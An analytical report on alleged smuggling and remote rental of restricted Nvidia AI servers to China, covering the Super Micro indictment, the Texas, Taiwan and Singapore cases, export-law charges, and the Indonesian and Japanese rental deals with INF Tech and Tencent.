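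Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, and it put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1 executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-center capacity for its purchases. The leases suggest that somebody at Super Micro had asked where the buyer could put so many machines, but the suspects were able to influence both the answer and the decision to resume shipping.

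Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. On the first leg, a customs officer would have seen an American company shipping goods to itself. If Company-1 was the true user, neither leg needed a license, so officers would have had no reason to stop the servers based on truthful shipping papers.

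Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. This reexport to a restricted destination clearly required a license, which the Justice Department says nobody involved had. But the boxes left from a foreign country, where American customs officers have no authority to open them. Super Micro's sales records would still have listed the servers as belonging to Company-1 in Southeast Asia.

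Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with non-working copies. An auditor who only counted boxes and compared serial numbers with a list would have found that everything matched. Trying to switch the machines on would have exposed the copies, because only a working server can identify its own chips. The Justice Department does not say how closely the auditor examined the machines.

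The last safeguard was a post-shipment verification, a visit in which the Commerce Department checks whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Before the visit in December 2025, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The indictment alleges that Sun also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

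The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say that it succeeded. Prosecutors filed the indictment only three months after the visit, which may have helped them make their case. But the visit came about seven months after the shipments of April and May 2025, and a check after delivery cannot bring back servers that are already in China, even if it exposes the people responsible.

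### The electricity that the servers would have needed

In October 2026, the criticism turned to Nvidia. US officials believe the company should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center power its orders required, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026). The argument is attractive because it doesn't require guessing the buyer's motives. A customer that orders more servers than it can power plans either to expand or to send them elsewhere.

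The value of the sales provides a check on the officials' number. The two estimates below assume that Company-1 spent the whole $2.5 billion on eight-chip servers. The first uses the $540,000 price from the Taiwanese case and the maximum power Nvidia specifies for its DGX B200. The second uses a price of $300,000 and the maximum power for the DGX H100. Both add 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses, a plausible allowance in a hot climate.

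| | Newer servers (B200) | Older servers (H100 or H200) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $540,000 | $300,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | about 4,600 | about 8,300 |
| Maximum power per server | 14.3 kilowatts | 10.2 kilowatts |
| Power for the servers alone | 66 megawatts | 85 megawatts |
| Power including cooling and losses | 93 megawatts | 119 megawatts |

The officials' 100 megawatts falls between the two results. The total could be lower, because servers seldom all run at their maximum together and some buildings are more efficient. If the newer servers drew three-quarters of their maximum and the building added only 30 percent, the total would be about 65 megawatts, which is still a very large installation. The $510 million of servers from those three weeks in 2025 would alone have needed about 19 to 24 megawatts on the assumptions in the table.

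The Japanese company DataSection plans to install 587 servers with a total of 4,696 B200 chips in a data center near Bangkok, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. Company-1's purchases would have filled eight to 14 data centers the size of this legitimate one.

A buyer may have innocent reasons to own more servers than it can power. AI chips have been scarce, so a company might order them before its building is ready, or divide them among several rented sites. OBON also had a plausible reason to buy many servers, since Reuters describes it as linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. These explanations become weaker the longer the servers sit unused, because they lose value quickly as Nvidia releases better ones and earn the company nothing while boxed in a warehouse. The August audit and the December verification both took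 place at rented warehouses. Even if every box had held a real server, an inspector should have asked why so many were not running.

In guidance published on 13 May 2025, BIS told exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data center could not confirm that it had the power, cooling and space for the servers it was ordering. Most of the three weeks had passed by then. But the Justice Department says Company-1 kept buying in 2025, and anyone who supplied it after 13 May had BIS's guidance on what to ask.

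Whether Nvidia should have noticed depends on what it knew. Super Micro was the seller and knew the size of each order. Nvidia was not the seller, but its own certificates and inspections gave it some information about the final buyers. If it knew how much Company-1 was buying through Super Micro, it could have done the calculation above in a few minutes. A forged lease could have satisfied a first inquiry, but a call to the landlord or the electricity company would have exposed it, since a 100-megawatt site needs a grid connection that is hard to fake. The officials' criticism therefore seems fair if Nvidia knew the order volumes, but the public record does not establish that it did.

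Nvidia has not publicly addressed electricity in any detail. When Bloomberg named OBON in May 2026, Nvidia told Reuters that it expected its partners to follow strict compliance at every level and that it would continue working with the government to enforce the rules. In that statement, Nvidia left the main responsibility with Super Micro, which is reasonable insofar as Super Micro sold the servers, but did not explain what it had done with the certificates it collects itself.

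Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports both remarks. Some Nvidia systems fill a whole cabinet, but a DGX H100 weighs about 130 kilograms, and any freight company can move it on a pallet. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, a senator asked Nvidia's board whether the company's statements about diversion had been accurate, and cited the $510 million in this case.

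Poor judgment by Nvidia would not by itself be a crime. Much would depend on what its employees knew, and the export rules define knowledge broadly. An employee who saw the order volumes, worked out that the buyer could not power the machines and approved more of them would be in serious legal trouble. If nobody at Nvidia compared the orders with the buyer's power capacity, the company was careless, but prosecutors would find it harder to prove that it knew.

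### Salespeople who check their own customers

Nvidia and Super Micro often leave the inspection of buyers to local salespeople, according to GZERO Media. A salesperson who reports that a warehouse looks suspicious may lose the customer and any bonus that depends on the order. Even an honest salesperson can easily accept a weak explanation from a good customer.

GZERO Media, citing the New York Times, also reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In the Super Micro case, the alleged conflict of interest involved more senior people. Liaw's job in business development was to win sales, but according to the indictment, he and Chang were also able to work against the compliance team's holds.

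Involving sales staff in the checks makes some sense because they visit customers, speak the local language and know which projects are real, while a compliance officer in California may know a Thai buyer only from its documents. A company can use the salespeople's knowledge and still leave the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the sale, but that requires enough independent staff. At Nvidia, about three dozen of 42,000 employees work on the global trade compliance team, The Business Times reports. Other employees may handle some of the checks, but the team's small size helps explain why salespeople do so much of the work.

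Nvidia has reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers in response to the investigations of Super Micro's sales (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). Chen also describes Chinese buyers as willing to pay almost any price. Such buyers can offer a middleman far more than an honest customer would, so a longer questionnaire will achieve little if the same salespeople fill it in.

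### Super Micro's defense

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. They refer to it only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", though the company has confirmed that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. In its first statement, reported by CNN, the company said it had a robust compliance program and was cooperating fully with the investigation.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said in a letter to stakeholders on 26 March that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and argued that the men had deceived the company too, Nonpro Archive reports. Liaw resigned from the board, and the company cut ties with all three men and appointed Deanna Luna as acting chief compliance officer. In April, it announced that its independent directors were investigating the events in the indictment and the wider compliance program, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy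 AlixPartners.

In August, after this independent review, Super Micro said that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The statement leaves out Liaw, who had been a senior vice president and a director until that spring, so it does not show that senior management as a whole was unaware at the time of the sales.

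The indictment partly supports the company's claim that it was a victim. Prosecutors say the defendants staged the dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's own compliance team, which would have been unnecessary if the company as a whole had agreed to the plan. But Super Micro also received the money from the sales. It reported sales of about $22 billion for the year to June 2025, so a customer that spent $2.5 billion over two years was large enough for management to notice. Shareholders have sued the company, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China. Fortune (2026) notes that Super Micro had broken export rules before.

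Super Micro could still be legally liable even though it has not been charged. An American court can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work if they act at least partly for its benefit, though prosecutors often choose not to charge a company that cooperates. BIS can also impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew where the goods were going. Super Micro could therefore face a penalty even if a court accepts that its own executives deceived it.

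## Other server-smuggling cases in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan

Liaw's seniority makes the Super Micro case unusual. Most of the other people accused of sending AI hardware to China ran small trading companies or worked in sales. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation that prosecutors announced in December 2025. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) covers the arrest of Greg Lui, a computer dealer. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports the accusations made by prosecutors in the port city of Keelung. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that went on to Malaysia.

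| Case | Hardware | Value | Route | Intermediary | Charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million | United States to Hong Kong and mainland China | Hao Global, a Houston company, and others | Smuggling and export offenses | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty; two other men in custody in December 2025 |
| Lui (California) | Servers with Nvidia chips, including H100s | More than $300 million (alleged) | Malaysia and Singapore, then China (alleged) | Lui's company, EarthMade Computer | Conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Arrested and arraigned 1 October 2026 |
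| Taiwan | 74 Super Micro servers with B300 chips | About $40 million (estimate) | Directly, through Indonesia, or through Japan and Hong Kong (alleged) | Flying Tiger Technology, a server reseller | Breach of trust and forgery | Charged 24 August 2026; one suspect wanted |
| Singapore | Dell and Super Micro servers that may contain Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination not established | Companies in Singapore | Fraud by false representation | Charged February 2025; the court adjourned the case later that year |

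The values in the table measure different things. The Texas figure covers chips that Hao Global and its owner exported or tried to export, while the Singapore figure is the prosecutors' total for the transactions in the case. Taiwanese prosecutors put no value on the shipments, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026). The $40 million for Taiwan is an estimate that values each of the 74 servers at its American price of about $550,000.

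### A Houston company and a California dealer

Alan Hao Hsu, an American citizen, pleaded guilty, as did his company, Hao Global. Two other businessmen face charges, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Benlin Yuan, a Canadian, ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese national, owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each man conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, and that the network misdescribed the chips and their destination in export papers.

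The local news site Covering Katy reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence. It also reports that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In all, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, less than a third of the value in Hsu's case alone, although officials described the operation as shutting the network down. Texas Scorecard's *Feds Uncover Houston Operation Moving Advanced AI Technology to China* reports that the court had set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

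Lui's alleged method was closer to the one in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he and others gave American manufacturers false documents naming acceptable buyers and destinations, exported the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, and then had them sent to China. Sales to genuine customers in either country needed no license at the time, so false documents could keep BIS from reviewing the order, as allegedly happened with the Bangkok buyer.

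Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million in one order, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. That is about $281,000 per server. If the rest cost about the same, $300 million would have bought nearly 1,100 servers.

The indictment also alleges that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. A freight company normally charges for moving goods and doesn't pay the seller for them. If the account is accurate, EarthMade's bank could have noticed that the payments were odd without knowing anything about chips.

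An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors referred only to "buyers in China", and the Justice Department's announcement names no government agency as a customer. A sale to the state would be stronger evidence of military risk than a sale to a Chinese internet company.

### A site visit in Taiwan that found nothing wrong

The Taiwanese case is the most detailed of the four and includes a failed inspection. Nvidia and Super Micro required buyers of these servers to be on an approved list, state the end user and end use, and promise not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, employees of both companies also had to visit the site.

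Flying Tiger got onto the list and applied for 130 servers, which it said it would install in rented space at Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-center operator. Employees of Nvidia and Super Micro visited in September 2025. Only some of the visitors were in on the plan, according to *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, an account of the indictment from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). The defendants allegedly presented a price quotation as a lease and hid that the rented area could not support 130 servers.

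This was a much smaller version of the electricity problem that American officials raised about OBON. At about 14 kilowatts each, 130 servers need roughly 1.8 megawatts before cooling. An engineer could have checked in an afternoon whether the rented area had that much power. But prosecutors say a project manager at Chief Telecom helped make the arrangement look real, so a call to the landlord might have produced another false answer.

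Prosecutors call an Nvidia distribution manager the key figure in releasing the servers. According to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he allegedly concealed that the buyer lacked the money and that Chinese companies were paying. The article also reports that two Super Micro sales managers earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on the sales.

Super Micro approved all 130 servers. Prosecutors say 16 went directly from Taiwan to China, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. When the exporter declared that the last 56 were going to Japan, customs officers became suspicious and demanded a permit, and those servers never left Taiwan.

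Reports differ on whether eight or nine people were charged, because the ninth faces charges only over money allegedly taken from the distributor. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. Super Micro said its own cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees.

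### Why prosecutors add other charges

To convict someone of a crime under the Export Control Reform Act, American prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which means he knew his conduct was illegal. A server dealer can say that he trusted his customer, or that he misunderstood a rule that BIS has had to explain repeatedly. A forged document or false label is much harder to explain away, and prosecutors can use it both to prove a separate offense and to show that the defendant knew he had something to hide.

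Each additional charge also covers conduct that the export charge might not cover. A false export filing can be a crime even if officers stop the goods at the airport. American smuggling law applies to people who buy, hide or help transport goods before export if they know someone intends to export them illegally, so prosecutors can charge a warehouse owner or driver who never dealt with BIS. Money-laundering charges let prosecutors pursue the payments, which are often easier to trace than the servers.

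Lui faces up to 20 years in prison for the export conspiracy, 20 for the money-laundering conspiracy and 10 for smuggling, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. A jury can convict him of one charge even if it has doubts about another.

Prosecutors can also bargain over which charges to bring. Covering Katy lists Hsu's maximum terms as 10 years for smuggling and five for export violations. A violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years, so the five-year term suggests he pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, probably one concerning false export information. Hsu avoided the charge with the longest sentence, and prosecutors got a cooperating witness.

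Convictions on these charges are also a poor measure of how much hardware reached China, because a defendant can be guilty of conspiracy or a false filing even if no server arrived there.

### Why Singapore and Taiwan use their own laws

Although BIS can forbid a sale between two companies in Taipei, a Taiwanese court cannot convict anyone of breaking an American regulation. The United States could charge the people involved, as it did with Super Micro's Taiwan manager, but it would have to take them into custody. It has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, and most countries extradite a suspect only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law.

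Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors therefore charged the three men with lying to the companies that supplied the servers. Two allegedly said in 2024 that the servers would stay with the authorized customer, and the third allegedly named a false end user in 2023. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, the same maximum as for an American export violation.

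Under this approach, prosecutors do not have to prove where the servers are now. Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia, but that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. The charges could succeed even if every server is still in Malaysia, so a conviction would not establish that any of them reached China. People nevertheless often cite the case as smuggling to China.

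Taiwan has its own permit system for strategic high-tech goods, which customs used to stop the 56 servers, but the reported charges in the main case are forgery and breach of trust. A person commits breach of trust by betraying a duty to manage someone else's affairs. Prosecutors had to identify harm to Nvidia and Super Micro, and they listed damage to the companies' reputations, a fall in share prices, and late deliveries after customs began inspecting all the companies' exports of these products.

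Both countries therefore treat the server maker as the victim. This works well when a buyer deceives the company or an employee betrays it, but would work badly if management had known the real destination and approved the sale, because nobody would have deceived the company.

Other transit countries may have fewer options. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that the European Union's export list does not cover this trade. Malaysia's government has acknowledged that it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports of chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), although it announced a permit requirement for American AI chips in July 2025. The American license requirement of November 2026 lets officials examine many buyers in Malaysia and Singapore before shipment, but it does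 not create an offense under Malaysian law that police there could investigate after the servers leave.

### Servers in Malaysia advertised to Russian buyers

Some sellers advertise restricted chips almost openly. In late 2026 WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, published an analysis of Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese hardware reseller. Runli had posted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips on a Russian-language Telegram channel since November 2025, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. On 12 October 2026 Runli offered 80 B300 servers, each with eight chips, that it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped through Hong Kong to Russia.

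WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records show that Runli sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over three years, but they do not identify who made the processors. One customer, the electronics company PSK Patriot, says it supplies Russian defense orders, and the EU sanctioned it in October 2026. That makes the trade worrying, but PSK Patriot may have bought ordinary servers. The 80 machines may not exist, since a broker can advertise stock that it hopes to find after a customer pays.

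TechRadar describes the proposed route as leaving a legal gray zone once the servers left Malaysia. But if Runli owned them, a supplier already needed a license to deliver them to it in Malaysia, because Runli is headquartered in China. If Runli was only a broker for a Malaysian owner, the delivery in Malaysia might have been lawful, but the shipment to Hong Kong would still have required a license. On 19 November, the day the new rule took effect, Runli told its followers that having stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that it could be legally re-exported, although there had never been such a guarantee for Russia.

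An earlier report, based on trade data, gives stronger evidence about this market. According to GZERO Media's summary of a Bloomberg analysis, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai sold Russian companies more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100 chips between April and August 2024. GZERO Media wrote that it was unclear what the United States could do, because India is not bound by American sanctions. The reexport rules do apply to such a sale, but American officials would need India's help, or a defendant who travels outside India, to enforce them.

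### Are servers too large to smuggle?

Investigators have mostly dealt with eight-chip servers. The 16 that allegedly went straight from Taiwan to China weighed about two tonnes together if each was as heavy as a DGX H100, which is an ordinary load for a freight company. In the Texas case the goods were chips, so the size of a server did not matter. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's systems were too big to smuggle, but he was referring partly to its newest products, such as the GB300 NVL72, a full cabinet of 72 chips that weighs well over a tonne.

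Chinese buyers were obtaining complete servers with restricted chips well before these prosecutions. *Tech war*, a 2024 article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, reported public tenders showing that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a provincial earthquake agency were among the buyers of such servers from Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Some of those machines may have entered China before the rules covered them, so the tenders do not prove smuggling in each case.

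In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that a GB300 NVL72 cabinet found in a Shanghai data center was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post reports that the company traced it by serial number, and that financing documents linked it to a site associated with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Gigabyte said it had obtained the required permits and a promise not to resell to restricted destinations. It had no obvious reason to invent a connection to its own customer, so its confirmation is good evidence that the cabinet reached Shanghai. How it got there is still unknown, but the chips sit in removable trays, so it could have been shipped in parts.

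Nvidia has a better argument that diverted servers are hard to run. It told Reuters in April 2026 that diversion was "a recipe for failure" as systems became larger and more complex, and that it gave diverted systems no service or support. A buyer with a broken cooling system or a faulty chip-to-chip link would miss the manufacturer's help. But buyers in China were still paying about $1 million for an eight-chip B300 server that month, against $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which carries the Reuters report.

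The Taiwanese figures fit those prices. Prosecutors say the man still wanted made $21.2 million from the 74 servers after paying for them, or about $287,000 each. If he paid $500,000 to $550,000 per server, he resold them for roughly $790,000 to $840,000. That is between the Chinese prices of about $570,000 in late 2025 and $1 million by April 2026, and most of the servers left Taiwan between those dates. The purchase price is uncertain, because prosecutors had valued the servers at about $312,500 each in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Smuggling was evidently very profitable for this seller until customs intervened, although Nvidia called it "a losing proposition" after Lui's arrest.

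Enforcement seems to have made buying a smuggled server a worse deal. Reuters' sources attributed the price rise partly to the Super Micro prosecution and the wider crackdown, and partly to strong Chinese demand. Some companies that could no longer afford a server were considering renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, the 7 million yuan price of a smuggled B300 server would pay for about 37 months of rental, compared with 21 months at the late-2025 price of 4 million yuan. The owner would also have to pay for electricity and repairs, and Nvidia would probably release a faster chip long before the 37 months were over.

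## Chinese companies renting chips in Indonesia and Japan

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country without smuggling anything. Until November 2026, the operator usually didn't need a license either, because BIS did not consider computing as a service to be an export. News organizations have traced two large rental deals. An Indonesian telecom company rented chips to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. Datasection, the Japanese company that is also planning a data center near Bangkok, reportedly rented chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat.

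Both deals involve Blackwell chips, the generation Nvidia introduced after the H100. This generation includes the B200, B300 and GB200, and the US government did not allow their sale to China when the companies made these deals.

| | INF Tech | Tencent (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Server maker | Aivres, in California | Giga Computing and Inventec, both Taiwanese |
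| Owner | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Datasection |
| Host | Indosat's site in Jakarta | Sites near Osaka and in Sydney |
| Intermediary | Aivres introduced the tenant | NowNaw Japan |
| Chips | 2,304 GB200s | 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s |
| Price of the hardware | About $100 million | $272 million and $521 million |
| Value of the rental | Undisclosed | $406 million and $800 million |
| Length of the rental | Undisclosed | Probably three years |

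### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia in California and sold Indosat 32 racks with 72 chips each. Indosat had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025. Indosat paid $100 million for the racks, which gives little indication of what INF Tech pays in rent.

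Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech. People from Fudan attended the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract. The timing of the purchase could matter legally, because BIS now interprets its 2023 rule to cover servers "for" a Chinese tenant that rents more than half of a data center's computing power. INF Tech may have rented all 32 racks, but its share also depends on what else Indosat runs at the site. Under BIS's interpretation, Aivres needed a license to ship the racks if that share was above half.

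Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres' parent company, according to PC Gamer. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Nvidia could still sell to Aivres without a license, because the headquarters test applies only to companies outside the United States and Aivres itself was not on the Entity List. Inspur's one-third stake would not have brought Aivres under BIS's suspended rule on affiliates, which applied only to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

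The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, describes Aivres as Inspur's renamed American subsidiary and mentions federal investigations into exports through Southeast Asia. An automatic summary is weak evidence, and its account of the ownership differs slightly from PC Gamer's.

Lawyers considered the rental legal as long as INF Tech did no work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, Fudzilla reports. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers went through the same checks, and that INF Tech never got physical access to the chips. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any shipments. But the lawyers' condition depends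 on what a tenant later runs on the machines, which Nvidia can't establish by clearing a partner in advance.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for the deal. The racks have a combined TPP of more than 80 million, about three times what one buyer could have received in a year under the rule's license exception. BIS could have granted the license, so Tom's Hardware's claim that the rule would have prevented the deal is probably too strong.

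INF Tech wanted to expand with data-center operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Indosat has much larger plans, and in August 2026 it launched a business called Zankore with Nvidia, Nokia and the Qatari telecom group Ooredoo. Zankore's target is one gigawatt, with about 200 megawatts due in the first half of 2027, according to a sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific's AI demand* (2026). That first stage could power more than a thousand racks of the planned type, compared with 32 in the INF Tech deal. Indosat was also seeking a loan of about $2 billion to buy chips, according to w.media's *Indosat seeks US$ 2 billion loan to buy advanced chips* (2026). The partners say Zankore will serve the Asia-Pacific region, which could include Chinese tenants if BIS permits it.

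### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection was known mainly for data analytics and marketing services until it began buying AI servers in 2025. Its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced that "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" would use 5,000 B200s at a planned data center in Osaka Prefecture. Datasection reached this customer through NowNaw Japan, a partner company in Tokyo, and has not confirmed the customer's identity.

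The Financial Times and Barron's both identified the customer as Tencent. Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times also cited unnamed sources. Their agreement is fairly good evidence, although they may have spoken to the same people.

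*Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, an article on the Russian site ServerNews, relays these prices from the Financial Times. The first contract was worth $406 million, and Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for the Osaka servers. The second contract, for a data center in Sydney, was worth $800 million, and the first 10,000 B300s there cost $521 million.

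ServerNews reports that most of the 15,000 chips are reserved for Tencent for three years, but also that the customer's contract runs for five years, with a possible two-year extension. The three-year term fits the prices better. Over three years, the Osaka contract works out to $3.09 per chip per hour and the Sydney contract to $3.04, if each covers only the chips listed above. Over five years, the Sydney price would fall to $1.83, and Tencent would pay far less for the newer chips than for the older ones.

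All the parties said they complied with the law, and Datasection also said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. ServerNews describes Tencent as the only client at the Osaka site, so on BIS's current reading of the rules, the servers there were "for" a Chinese company and the supplier needed a license to deliver them. A written approval would be a strong defense for every company involved if the officials who gave it knew about Tencent, but a much weaker one if they knew only about a Japanese buyer and an unnamed cloud company.

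Datasection can end the agreements if Washington tightens its rules. It said demand was high enough that it could easily find other customers. In the worst case, it expected to stop operating for about a week.

Datasection's sales for the year to March 2026 were 33.6 billion yen (about $217 million), more than ten times the previous year's, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). About 30.5 billion yen of this came through NowNaw. Datasection forecast another 79.9 billion yen from the same customer relationship for the following year.

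The chips' location is harder to establish. Datasection said in May 2026 that its software was operating 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand. But the Sydney site, delayed by late deliveries, and a new Japanese site in Inzai, near Tokyo, were both due to start in stages from July. The 20,180 figure is close to the total planned for the company's first three sites, so it may include chips that were not yet working. In July, Datasection (2026) described a site still in preparation as its "first AI data centre in Japan". This is hard to reconcile with Tencent's use of thousands of B200s near Osaka since 2025, unless Datasection leases space there and doesn't count the building as its own. Somebody was certainly using a large number of chips, because the company was earning about 4.5 billion yen a month from them by October 2025.

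The remote-access rule of November 2026 can require a license for hardware used in rentals of this size. Nvidia has also started to require its partners to provide 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the customer behind NowNaw is Tencent, Datasection fell far short of that share in the year to March 2026, because about nine-tenths of its sales went through NowNaw. To meet the requirement, it would have to find new tenants for a large part of its capacity or reduce Tencent's share.

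### Engineers who carried their data to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes how one unnamed Chinese developer moved its data abroad to train a model. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. That would be roughly 2,400 chips if each server had eight.

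The engineers chose to fly because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. A connection ten times faster would take about a week, so the transfer would have taken months only if their line was fairly slow or shared. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left China.

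The developer took steps to hide its role. It had first used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. To avoid questions at Malaysian customs, the engineers divided the drives among four suitcases, whereas the year before they had packed them all in one.

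The rental itself probably needed no license from BIS, but there was still a reason to hide the tenant's identity, because Nvidia and its vendors could refuse to supply a data center whose customers worried them. The data center already knew who its tenant was, so the new company could mislead only people further up the supply chain. A server maker that asked for a list of tenants would have seen a Malaysian name.

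In June 2025 the Malaysian government said it was verifying the account, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). Similar rentals had begun earlier. In June 2024 a company run by Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, put more than 300 H100 servers into a data center in Brisbane with money from investors in Dubai and the United States. Three weeks later the servers were running computations for a company in Beijing, according to NDTV.

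### What a tenant gets and what it lacks

The Malaysian trip produced several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other hardware. The engineers flew home with the data, but they could have sent it over the internet, since 500 gigabytes takes about 11 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one, so the developer may be able to run it in China on weaker chips.

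For a single training run, a tenant is in almost the same position as an owner. But an owner can keep using the machines for years and start new runs whenever it likes, while a tenant has to renew its contract and may lose access halfway through a run if the host cancels. Tencent reportedly accepted a contract with that risk. It also had to wait when equipment for Sydney arrived late, although any buyer could have faced the same delay.

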